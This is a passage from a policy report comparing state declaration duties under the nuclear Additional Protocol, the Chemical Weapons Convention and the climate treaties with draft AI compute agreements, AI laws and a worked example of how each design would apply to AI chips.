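The protocol does not appear to have caused the conference to fail. According to the blog post, the main obstacle was a paragraph in which the United States insisted on naming Iran, which Iran would not accept. That paragraph remained in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, while the paragraph on the protocol did not. If the conference had succeeded, the parties would probably have endorsed the weaker wording.

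The drafts' paragraphs on the protocol would have changed nothing for the five nuclear-weapon states. The paragraphs encouraged states without a protocol to conclude one, which all five had already done, and contained no request for any of the five to widen its declarations or admit more inspectors.

### India's protocol

India obtained light terms without belonging to the NPT. Its protocol, which entered into force on 25 July 2014, does not provide for complementary access. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it requires India to report only nuclear-related exports, not fuel-cycle research, imports or uranium mining. If so, it is even narrower than Russia's protocol.

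The Center notes that India enjoys many of the arrangements designed for nuclear-weapon states, although the IAEA does not recognise it as one. This is open to criticism because India, which kept its nuclear weapons and stayed out of the NPT, has fewer duties than South Africa, which dismantled its weapons, joined the treaty and has had the full protocol in force since 2002. Other governments could conclude that a country gets easier terms by arming itself and waiting, which the treaty's 1967 cut-off date was supposed to prevent.

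India's limited protocol has a reasonable defence, because the IAEA would probably have got nothing from India if it had insisted on the full text. India never promised to give up nuclear weapons, so inspectors searching for undeclared military work there would have no promise to verify. The Model Protocol's foreword also allowed for the possibility that states outside the two NPT classes would accept only some measures. India's export reports may help the IAEA's work in other countries, whereas Israel and Pakistan have no protocol and had not begun to negotiate one.

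India also accepts more ordinary inspection than its protocol suggests. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 lists sixteen facilities in India that were under safeguards or contained safeguarded material (eleven power reactors, three fuel plants and two stores), compared with ten in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. The IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in India remained in peaceful activities, and did not add the phrase about permitted withdrawals that it uses for the five.

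The defence is convincing on inspectors' access but weaker on declarations. A protocol meant to help the IAEA detect weapons programmes in other countries should cover research and manufacturing for foreign partners as well as exports. Russia reports this research and manufacturing without admitting inspectors, so India's refusal of access does not explain why it would leave them out.

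## Chemical weapons and climate treaties: heavier duties for some parties

Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states accept the least inspection even though they have the most to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, instead places heavier duties on states that have the weapons. It bans chemical weapons for every party, so a state that joins with a stockpile has to declare it, admit inspectors and destroy it, while a state without one reports mainly on its chemical industry. The climate treaties also give some parties heavier reporting duties than others, at first through a list of developed countries drawn up in 1992 and more recently through allowances for developing countries with limited capacity.

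### What a state with chemical weapons must do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives the declarations and carries out the inspections. The convention has 193 parties. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, lists the four states that are not parties: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed the convention but not ratified it.

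The convention does not name any class of possessor states. According to the OPCW's *Article III*, every party must declare within 30 days of joining whether it has chemical weapons and whether it has had a site for producing them at any time since 1 January 1946. Most parties answer no. A party that answers yes takes on the duties in this table, which come from the convention's text as published by the OPCW.

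| Stage | Stockpiles | Production sites |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of joining | Declare exact locations, quantities and a detailed inventory, with a general plan for destruction | Declare every site since 1946, with a general plan for destruction |
| Straight after the declaration | Admit inspectors; move weapons only to a destruction plant | Admit inspectors; stop all production |
| Within 90 days of joining | | Close the sites |
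| Start of destruction | Within two years of joining | Within one year of joining |
| Each year | Send a detailed plan 60 days ahead and a progress report within 60 days afterwards | Send a progress report within 90 days after the year ends |
| Original deadline | April 2007 | April 2007 |

The possessor normally also pays for inspecting its stockpiles, while the parties share the OPCW's other costs according to the UN's scale of contributions. If the possessor converts a production site to peaceful use instead of destroying it, inspectors may enter any part of the site at any time for the next ten years.

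Eight states declared stockpiles, according to the OPCW (2025) in its report on 2024: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one state that asked the OPCW not to name it. Together they declared about 72,300 tonnes, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the last of it in the United States in July 2023.

The convention requires both inspectors and monitoring instruments at the places where a state stores or destroys its weapons. Gardner (2021), in *DTRA Accomplishes Chemical Weapons Treaty Mission during COVID-19 Pandemic*, reports that for the American destruction plants this typically meant five OPCW inspectors at each plant, working around the clock all year. Two plants were operating at the time, in Colorado and Kentucky, so this came to about 3,650 inspector-days a year. The OPCW's 200 inspections of chemical industry worldwide in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days.

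Despite its heavier duties, the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons sixteen years after the original deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* notes that the country requested and received extensions. But inspectors monitored the stockpile throughout the delay, so other governments knew how much remained.

A more serious weakness is that the heavier duties begin with the possessor's own declaration. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed that these had been destroyed by January 2016. But the OPCW was never able to verify that the declaration was complete, and it later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out some chemical attacks. The convention lets any party that suspects another of cheating request a challenge inspection at short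 notice anywhere in the other's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No party has ever requested one, even in Syria.

### Industrial thresholds that apply to everyone

Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates civilian industry in every member state. It sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total, whatever its size or history. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant legitimate uses and industry makes them in large quantities, while Schedule 2 chemicals fall between Schedules 1 and 3.

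The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists the thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals, which apply to each plant that produces, processes or consumes one of them.

| Schedule 2 chemical | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Marked with an asterisk in part A (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
| Any other in part A | 100 kg a year | 1 tonne a year |
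| Part B (e.g. thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas) | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |

Suppose a factory uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Its government must declare the factory, but the OPCW does not routinely inspect it. If the factory uses twelve tonnes in 2026, it crosses the higher threshold for inspection. It stays open to inspection until the end of 2029, even if it returns to five tonnes the next year, because the rule covers the previous three calendar years. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to more, and come no more than twice a year. They check the production figures, look for diversion and take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

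These rules would be the same in Germany, Brazil, China or the United States, and they would not depend on who bought the ink. Under the British Additional Protocol, by contrast, whether a factory is declared at all can depend on its foreign customers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's industry rules are the same for every party, but the burdens are very unequal because the chemical industry is concentrated in a minority of countries. At the end of 2024, only 80 of the 193 parties had any industrial facility to declare. For Schedule 2 chemicals, 37 parties had declarable facilities and 24 had facilities large enough to inspect. A state with a big chemical industry therefore receives many inspectors, while a state without one receives none.

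The convention also requires both the exporting and the importing state to report a transfer, so the two reports can be compared, much as the IAEA matches export reports with importers' confirmations. Of 807 declarable transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, 567 showed discrepancies between the two governments' figures. Most of these must be errors or differences in counting, since it is implausible that 70 per cent of the transfers went to weapons programmes. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions but poor evidence of diversion.

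### Inspections in China and the United States

China had received more than 726 OPCW inspections by July 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025). *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, reports 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial facilities. Those 508 make up about a tenth of all the industry inspections the OPCW has carried out.

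Many of the others probably concerned weapons that the Japanese army left in China at the end of the Second World War. The OPCW made thirteen such inspections in China in 2024. The convention requires Japan to destroy these weapons and pay for the work, even though they are in China. The white paper complains that Japan has missed four deadlines.

The Commerce Department bureau that handles these visits announced the hundredth inspection of American industry in November 2008 (BIS 2008). That figure cannot be compared with the Chinese total because it is eighteen years old and leaves out the weapons sites, where the OPCW did most of its American work.

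The white paper also states that China has received more inspections than any other party. This is plausible for industrial inspections, because China also reports having the most declared facilities, but doubtful for inspections of all kinds. By August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, and the United States had held more than a third of the declared stockpile. If only a quarter of those inspections took place there, the American total would be about 880 before counting industrial plants. The number of inspections is also a poor measure of the burden, since a four-day visit to a factory and a six-week shift at a destruction plant may each count as one.

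China's record under the convention contrasts with its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors no complementary access. Two differences help reconcile these positions. Inspectors in Chinese chemical plants are checking China's promise to give up chemical weapons, whereas China never promised to give up nuclear weapons. China's competitors also accept chemical inspections on the same terms, so the commercial objection that Germany and Japan had in the 1960s does not apply. China's record suggests that a major power will accept hundreds of visits to its industry when the rule binds its rivals too, but it does not show that China would accept them under a treaty that left its rivals out.

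The U.S. Code allows the President to refuse a Chemical Weapons Convention inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The wording resembles the national security exclusion in the American Additional Protocol, which the IAEA agreed to, but this exemption exists only in American law. Using it to refuse a challenge inspection would probably breach the convention, which gives the inspected state no right of refusal.

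### The climate convention's two lists

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change requires all parties to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but it sets different duties for two groups. Annex I lists the developed countries. These are the states that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1992, plus Russia and other former communist countries of Europe. The list now contains 43 parties, including the European Union. All other parties are called non-Annex I parties. The reasoning was that the industrialised countries had caused most of the problem and could best afford to deal with it.

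Over the following two decades, the parties turned this division into two separate reporting systems.

| | Annex I parties | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions inventory | Every year by 15 April, normally covering each year from 1990 to two years before the report | No annual inventory; data for selected years inside broader reports |
| National communication on policies and emissions | About every four years | In principle every four years from 2010, depending on funding |
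| Shorter report every two years | From 2014 | From 2014, depending on capacity and support; optional for the least developed countries and small island states |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert teams review each inventory | A technical analysis that had to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty" |

Outsiders could learn far more about emissions from Annex I countries than from others. China sent its first national communication in 2004, with an inventory for 1994, and its second in 2012, with an inventory for 2005. Between those two reports, it became the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, was by then reporting every year because it had joined Annex I in the late 1990s.

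The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used the same division for a much heavier duty. It set binding limits on emissions, but only for Annex I parties. Before the negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

### The Paris Agreement's single framework

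The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no annexes. Its Article 13 creates one reporting framework for all parties, with flexibility for "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". The parties worked out the details at Katowice, Poland, in 2018. Every party sends a biennial transparency report, and the same kind of expert team reviews each one. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

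Flexibility applies only to particular reporting rules. The standard inventory covers seven gases for every year from 1990 to two years before the report. A developing country that cannot manage this may start its yearly series in 2020, provided it also covers the reference year for its climate target. It may end the series a year earlier than other countries, and it may leave out up to four gases that it has neither reported before nor included in its plans.

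Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility, and the review team may not question the decision. In this respect the rule resembles the American national security exclusion. But unlike the United States, a country using flexibility must identify each rule it is relaxing, describe what prevents it from complying and estimate when it will improve, so readers can see what is missing from its report and why.

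The single framework has not fully replaced the old lists. Developed countries must report on the money they provide to others, while developing countries are only encouraged to do so. Annex I parties must still submit annual inventories under the 1992 convention. The Paris Agreement uses "developed" and "developing" without defining them, so whether a state can claim flexibility depends largely on how it describes itself.

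### The American position in these treaties

The United States remains a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its duties as a possessor mostly ended once it had destroyed its stockpile, although the OPCW made four visits in 2024 to check the destruction of leftover waste at the Kentucky plant. US industry is still subject to the convention's thresholds.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. That same month, President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. Withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after the UN receives formal notice, so in December 2026 the United States is still legally a party to the convention and still owes a greenhouse gas inventory every year. It missed the April 2025 deadline.

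These treaties give mixed evidence on whether heavier duties drive powerful states away. Kyoto suggests that they do, since the Senate objected specifically to commitments that fell on one list of countries. Paris is much weaker evidence. The United States left an agreement that had largely replaced the two lists, and the Trump administration complained mainly about economic costs and payments to other countries, not reporting. The chemical convention is a counterexample, because the United States accepted years of continuous inspection. But it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and would gain from a treaty that made others do the same.

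### How holdings, lists and capacity age

These treaties give a state extra duties based on what it holds, whether it is named on a list, or how much it is able to do. All three criteria may apply to nearly the same states when a treaty is signed, but the choice among them matters a great deal thirty years later, when they may apply to different states.

Duties based on holdings change as the holdings change, without new negotiation. Syria took on the duties of a possessor when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the United States shed most of them when it destroyed its last weapons. A factory can cross the Schedule 2 threshold in one year and drop below it in another. A state can also end the duty by giving up what it holds, which is what the other parties want.

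This system's definitions of what counts become outdated. A chemist can invent a nerve agent that is on no schedule, and the parties then have to add it. They changed Schedule 1 for the first time in 2019, to cover the Novichok agents, more than a year after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. Numerical thresholds also become outdated if a smaller quantity becomes dangerous. This problem is likely to be worse for computer chips, which improve much faster than chemicals do.

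A list of named states, such as Annex I, requires no measurement. Every government knows whether it is listed, and a state cannot avoid its duties by hiding a stockpile. But a list can become outdated. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 and is still outside Annex I, as are Singapore and Qatar, while much poorer Ukraine is inside. The parties can add a state only with its consent, and states have little reason to volunteer for heavier duties. Those that did join later, such as Malta and Cyprus, were mostly small European countries with their own reasons for joining. The NPT is even more rigid, because it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

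Lists can be more flexible than this. The UN reviews its list of least developed countries every three years against published measures of income, health, education and economic vulnerability, and Bhutan left the list in 2023. But the UN's group of small island developing states has no income test, so Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, is still allowed to treat its Paris reports as optional, though it reports regularly.

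Duties based on capacity should hold up best over time, since they would grow with a state's ability to carry them out. But somebody has to judge that ability. The Paris rules let each state judge its own, which avoids a dispute over every report, but a country could keep claiming flexibility long after it stopped needing it. The main check is that the country publishes estimates of when it will improve, so other governments can point to a date that has passed.

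Capacity is a good reason to excuse a poor country from work it cannot do, or to give it help and more time. Unlike holdings, it does not explain why a rich country should admit inspectors to a particular building, which depends on what is in the building and what the country has promised about it. In the nuclear pattern, the parties with the largest holdings and the greatest capacity have lighter reporting duties. Of the three grounds, only a list would support that pattern, and only if those parties had helped to write it.

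## Draft AI agreements and AI laws: who must declare what

No treaty yet requires a state to declare its AI chips or its largest training runs. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the convention gives its signatories no duties aimed at general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Proposals for state declarations come mostly from researchers, and the main reporting rules in force are domestic laws that apply to companies.

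The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

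### Limits on training

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. The draft sets the same limits for every party.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report in advance, on-site approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it modifies an existing model | Prohibited |
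| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴. Even if worded identically for every country, the limit would restrict the United States and China the most, because most leading developers are there.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because training methods improve. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. For the same reason, the draft restricts research into better training methods and lets officials tighten the limits quickly. Officials may also permit larger training runs for purposes they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

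Other researchers would set the limit on training compute elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. The limit above which training becomes illegal ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A higher limit would leave far more of the leading developers' work legal.

### Chips, sites and training runs that a state declares

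The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia. A state must declare every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than sixteen H100s, whoever owns it. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would own a cluster this large, but a university department might.

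The declaration threshold of sixteen follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared would be too slow for most prohibited training.

Each party must make three kinds of report:

- Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, it submits a register of its clusters, with the location, type, number and connections of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
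- It gives at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and waits for approval.
- Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, it reports all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation.

These duties are heavier than those in the Model Additional Protocol, which gives states 180 days for most first declarations and requires most updates only once a year. Besides declarations, the draft requires a state to keep its clusters in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

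The reports go to a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, which has roughly the IAEA's role. It must protect the secrets it learns, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The text does not guarantee any other party the same access.

Outsiders could check the register much more easily for large sites than for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other sources can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100s, provided nobody is hiding them. If a state conceals its facilities, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s may escape notice. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a twelve-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. For small clusters, the technical body would depend mainly on owners' reports, sales records and informers. The IAEA similarly depended on governments' own reports when Iraq hid its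 weapons programme.

Scher and colleagues seem to recognise the difficulty. Article V of their draft requires all clusters to be registered within 120 days, but an appendix expects the smallest to take until the second year.

### Equal declarations, unequal powers

The United States and China would declare the same things as every other party, but they could do more with the declarations and with the treaty itself. At first, they would be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would act by consensus and could later admit others.

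| Subject | Every party | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | Reports each run in advance | Their inspectors must both approve each run, in writing and on site |
| Chip registers | Submits its own | Receive everyone's |
| Verification | May use its own intelligence | Each runs an independent verification effort, with all the technical body's information |
| Restricted research | Polices it at home | Interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations |
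| Challenge inspections | May request one | Either can block one |
| Suspected violations | May raise a concern | Decide together whether there was a violation |
| Amendments | May recommend them | Adopt them for everyone |

Suppose a university in Brazil has 24 H100s in one building and wants to train a model on them for two weeks. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would use about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Brazil would have to register the cluster and report the run, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to visit the university and approve the run. A university in California with the same chips would face the same declaration and inspection requirements, but one of its two inspectors would represent its own government, and no Brazilian inspector would have a say.

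The challenge inspection rule is the most favourable to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues model it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection. In their draft, either the United States or China can stop one alone, even if the suspected site is on its own territory. The two states with the most chips could therefore refuse inspections that every other state would have to accept.

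The two parties could still check each other. Routine monitoring would continue at their declared sites, and each could compare the other's full register with what its own intelligence services find. This might be adequate if the main danger is that one of them deceives the other. It would do little to protect the remaining parties if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations or to loosen the limits for themselves. The draft allows the Executive Council to adopt amendments without any other party's vote, whereas under the NPT the nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment but cannot adopt one alone.

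### Military and intelligence computing

The draft has no national security exclusion. If an intelligence agency has a cluster of more than sixteen H100s, its government must declare it, even if the agency never uses it for AI. Under Article VII, however, the technical body arranges a different way of checking each cluster, depending on how likely someone is to use it for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, tighter security and fewer visits by foreign inspectors.

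This is closer to managed access than to the American exclusion, which lets the United States leave an activity out of its declaration altogether. The draft also has a stronger fallback. If the technical body judges that the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off.

The veto is again the weak point, because each member of the Executive Council can overrule the technical body. The United States could reject an intrusive plan for one of its military data centres, and China could reject a lenient one. A smaller party with a secret site could do neither. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating sites differently could damage the agreement if governments see it as unfair.

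### Heavier disclosures for the two leaders before the treaty

An appendix to the draft gives the leading powers different declaration duties, but only during the years before the full treaty. It describes a series of stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the second stage, the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports on their "high-consequence AI systems". The reports cover each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of the data centres. They leave out algorithms and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The two governments also notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Other countries begin to voluntarily disclose how many large data centres and models they have.

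The leaders would therefore report more than anyone else, the reverse of the nuclear pattern. But they would report to each other, so the arrangement would reassure the United States and China while Brazil and Germany would learn little. The leaders' duties would also stop being extra under the full treaty, which holds everyone to the same, much higher standard.

### Two studies of how to verify declarations

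The draft depends on methods that two earlier studies examine in more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on large-scale AI in general. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from a possible agreement between the United States and China.

| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
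|---|---|---|
| What a state declares | How it uses large amounts of compute: the models, data and code | Where its AI chips are and what they are doing |
| States bound | States in general, including rivals determined to cheat | Mainly the United States and China, each checking the other |
| Scale | Thousands of chips working for several months | Any site able to contribute to a large training run, perhaps quite small ones |
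| Secret computing | Checks that do not reveal the contents; several ways to look for hidden sites | Tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret sites |

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors must confirm that the declared uses are what the state claims and that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes finding hidden data centres, presumably military as well as corporate ones. The possible rules they consider include limits on military AI, so military work is not automatically outside their scheme.

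To protect secrets, the proposal would use equipment rather than people to examine most of the sensitive material. For example, a trusted device might intercept the data passing between chips and report only whether it matches the declared work. The proposal has six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could be used soon, but the other three layers need more research, and until then a determined state could probably get round them.

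Scher and Thiergart rely more on tracking chips. A state reports its chips, inspectors visit to count them, and cameras show whether any leave. Tracking chips is easier than looking for secret buildings because few companies can make advanced AI chips. For newer chips, response times to servers around the world might show where they are. This method could suit a sensitive site because it needs no visit and may reveal only the general area.

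Both studies discuss compute accounting, a method for checking what the chips are doing. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares its work for a 30-day month, in which it has 7.2 million chip-hours available. If inspectors can confirm the use of 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could provide about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, too little to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A second month with the same gap would bring the total above the limit, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps over time. They would also have to include gaps at other sites, because developers can spread one training run across several data centres.

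An exclusion like the one in the American nuclear protocol would defeat the limit. A state could leave a military data centre with 10,000 chips undeclared, which would give it more than enough computing power to break the limit within days.

Scher and Thiergart also note that verification becomes easier if AI chips are concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments then have to cooperate. This is a practical reason to focus on states with many chips, but it does not justify giving them lighter duties.

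### Laws for the largest developers

The European Union and California already impose heavier reporting duties above a computing threshold, but on companies rather than states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the EU's AI Act as domestic regulation, in which one jurisdiction sets obligations for developers and computing providers operating within its borders. Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires the United States or China to declare anything to another government.

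| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million the previous year |
| Notice of crossing it | To the European Commission, within two weeks | None required |
| Risk | Test the model, then assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a report with each new model; the larger companies also publish a safety framework and follow it |
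| Reports to officials | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the larger companies also summarise the risks of using their models internally |
| National security | Does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Companies may remove sensitive passages from what they publish |
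| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", though the company can try to rebut this. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same class if its abilities or reach justify it, and can change the threshold as technology develops. Companies that had a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, so an American or Chinese company may have to send the Commission reports that its own government does not require.

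California bases a company's duties on two measures, the amount of computation used to train a model and the company's revenue. The training threshold of 10²⁶ operations works rather like the holdings that trigger duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while revenue is a rough measure of capacity. A small company that trains one very large model must publish information about it and report incidents, but is exempt from the most demanding paperwork. An executive order by President Biden included a federal reporting rule with the same training threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

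SB 53 lets a company cut passages from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing. The IAEA receives no comparable notice when American agencies remove an entry from the US declaration under the Additional Protocol.

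Neither law would work as a state declaration without major changes. Both impose duties based on the training of individual models, and neither requires a company to list its chips or data centres. A company with a million chips could use them all to run existing models without crossing either threshold again. Thresholds on training also fail to cover a government that trains a model for its own armed forces, and the EU deliberately excludes exclusively military systems. The laws show that legislators can impose heavier duties on the largest developers without naming them. Legislators did not need the developers' consent, whereas a treaty would need the consent of the states it burdens.

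### Proposals for different classes of state

No proposal from 2026 appears to give the leading AI states different declaration duties from other parties. In a survey published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compare thresholds and enforcement methods, but not duties for different classes of state. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

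The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) does call for unequal responsibility, shared according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation, and Chinese and British researchers led the work. The report says the technologically leading developers should be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of the most advanced models. It also objects that developing countries often bear heavy compliance burdens while having little influence on decisions.

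Under this approach, the leaders would probably do more than others, as in the climate treaties. But "leading developers" could mean countries or companies, and the declaration duties would depend heavily on which is meant. A rule for countries would need to set a test for which countries are leading and list what those countries must report.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States that join would track their most advanced AI chips and follow the safeguards of a new international agency. States that stay out would lose access to those chips. This divides members from non-members, whereas the NPT also divides its members into two classes. Scher and colleagues use the same incentive in their draft, which presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties.

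Governments have so far taken narrower steps. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models causes a serious incident. But in mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

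Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work. These arrangements resemble the first stage in Scher and colleagues' scenario, which also begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders. Neither government has publicly promised to report its chips, data centres or training runs to the other.

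## The nuclear designs applied to AI compute: a worked example

This example uses three imaginary states and invented numbers to show how much each nuclear design would reveal about AI compute. States A and B are the leading AI powers, and State C is an ordinary party to the agreement. The table counts accelerators (AI chips).

| Invented state | All accelerators | In defence use | Serving states that are not leading AI powers | Other civil use |
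|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 | 6,500,000 |
| B | 3,000,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 2,100,000 |
| C | 200,000 | 0 | – | 200,000 |

C accepts the full terms under every design, as non-nuclear-weapon states do when they conclude an Additional Protocol. To keep the arithmetic simple, all chips are equally fast, and each state has all its chips on its own territory, reports honestly and uses each chip for only one purpose.

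### What each design would declare

| Design | A declares | B declares | C declares | Total declared | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | 10,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 200,000 | 13,200,000 (100%) | 13,200,000 |
| American exclusion for defence | 8,500,000 | 2,400,000 | 200,000 | 11,100,000 (84%) | 11,100,000 |
| British link condition | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 2,500,000 (19%) | 2,500,000, mostly for limited reasons |
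| Russian and Chinese design | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 2,500,000 (19%) | 200,000 (1.5%) |
| Extra duties above 1,000,000 accelerators | 10,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 200,000 | 13,200,000 (100%) | 13,200,000, with 13,000,000 (98.5%) in the stricter tier |

The link condition removes far more than the exclusion does, because most of A's and B's chips serve their own companies and citizens. The Russian and Chinese design produces the same declarations as the British one, but inspectors could visit only C, which has one in every 66 chips. The last design reverses the nuclear pattern by requiring every state to declare everything and placing stricter duties, such as continuous monitoring, on any state with more than a million accelerators.

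The 84% for the American design is a best case, since it assumes that A and B withhold only defence chips. An exclusion can also cover nearby or connected civil sites, as it does in the Pentagon's nuclear rules. Suppose A's armed forces rent their 1.5 million chips in commercial data centres, where civil customers use another 1.5 million. If A withholds those data centres entirely, the civil chips also go undeclared, and the declared total falls to 9.6 million, or 73%.

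The effect of the link condition depends even more on its wording, because the assumption that each chip has one purpose is unrealistic. Unlike a rotor tube, which goes to one customer, an accelerator can work for a hospital in C and then for a bank in A. Suppose A and B spread their foreign work evenly over all their civil chips. If a state must report the whole scale of any operation with a foreign link, as the British nuclear text seems to require, every civil chip counts and the total rises to 11.1 million, or 84% of the world's chips. If it must report only the output connected with foreign customers, as in the French bill, the total stays at the equivalent of 2.5 million chips, or 19%.

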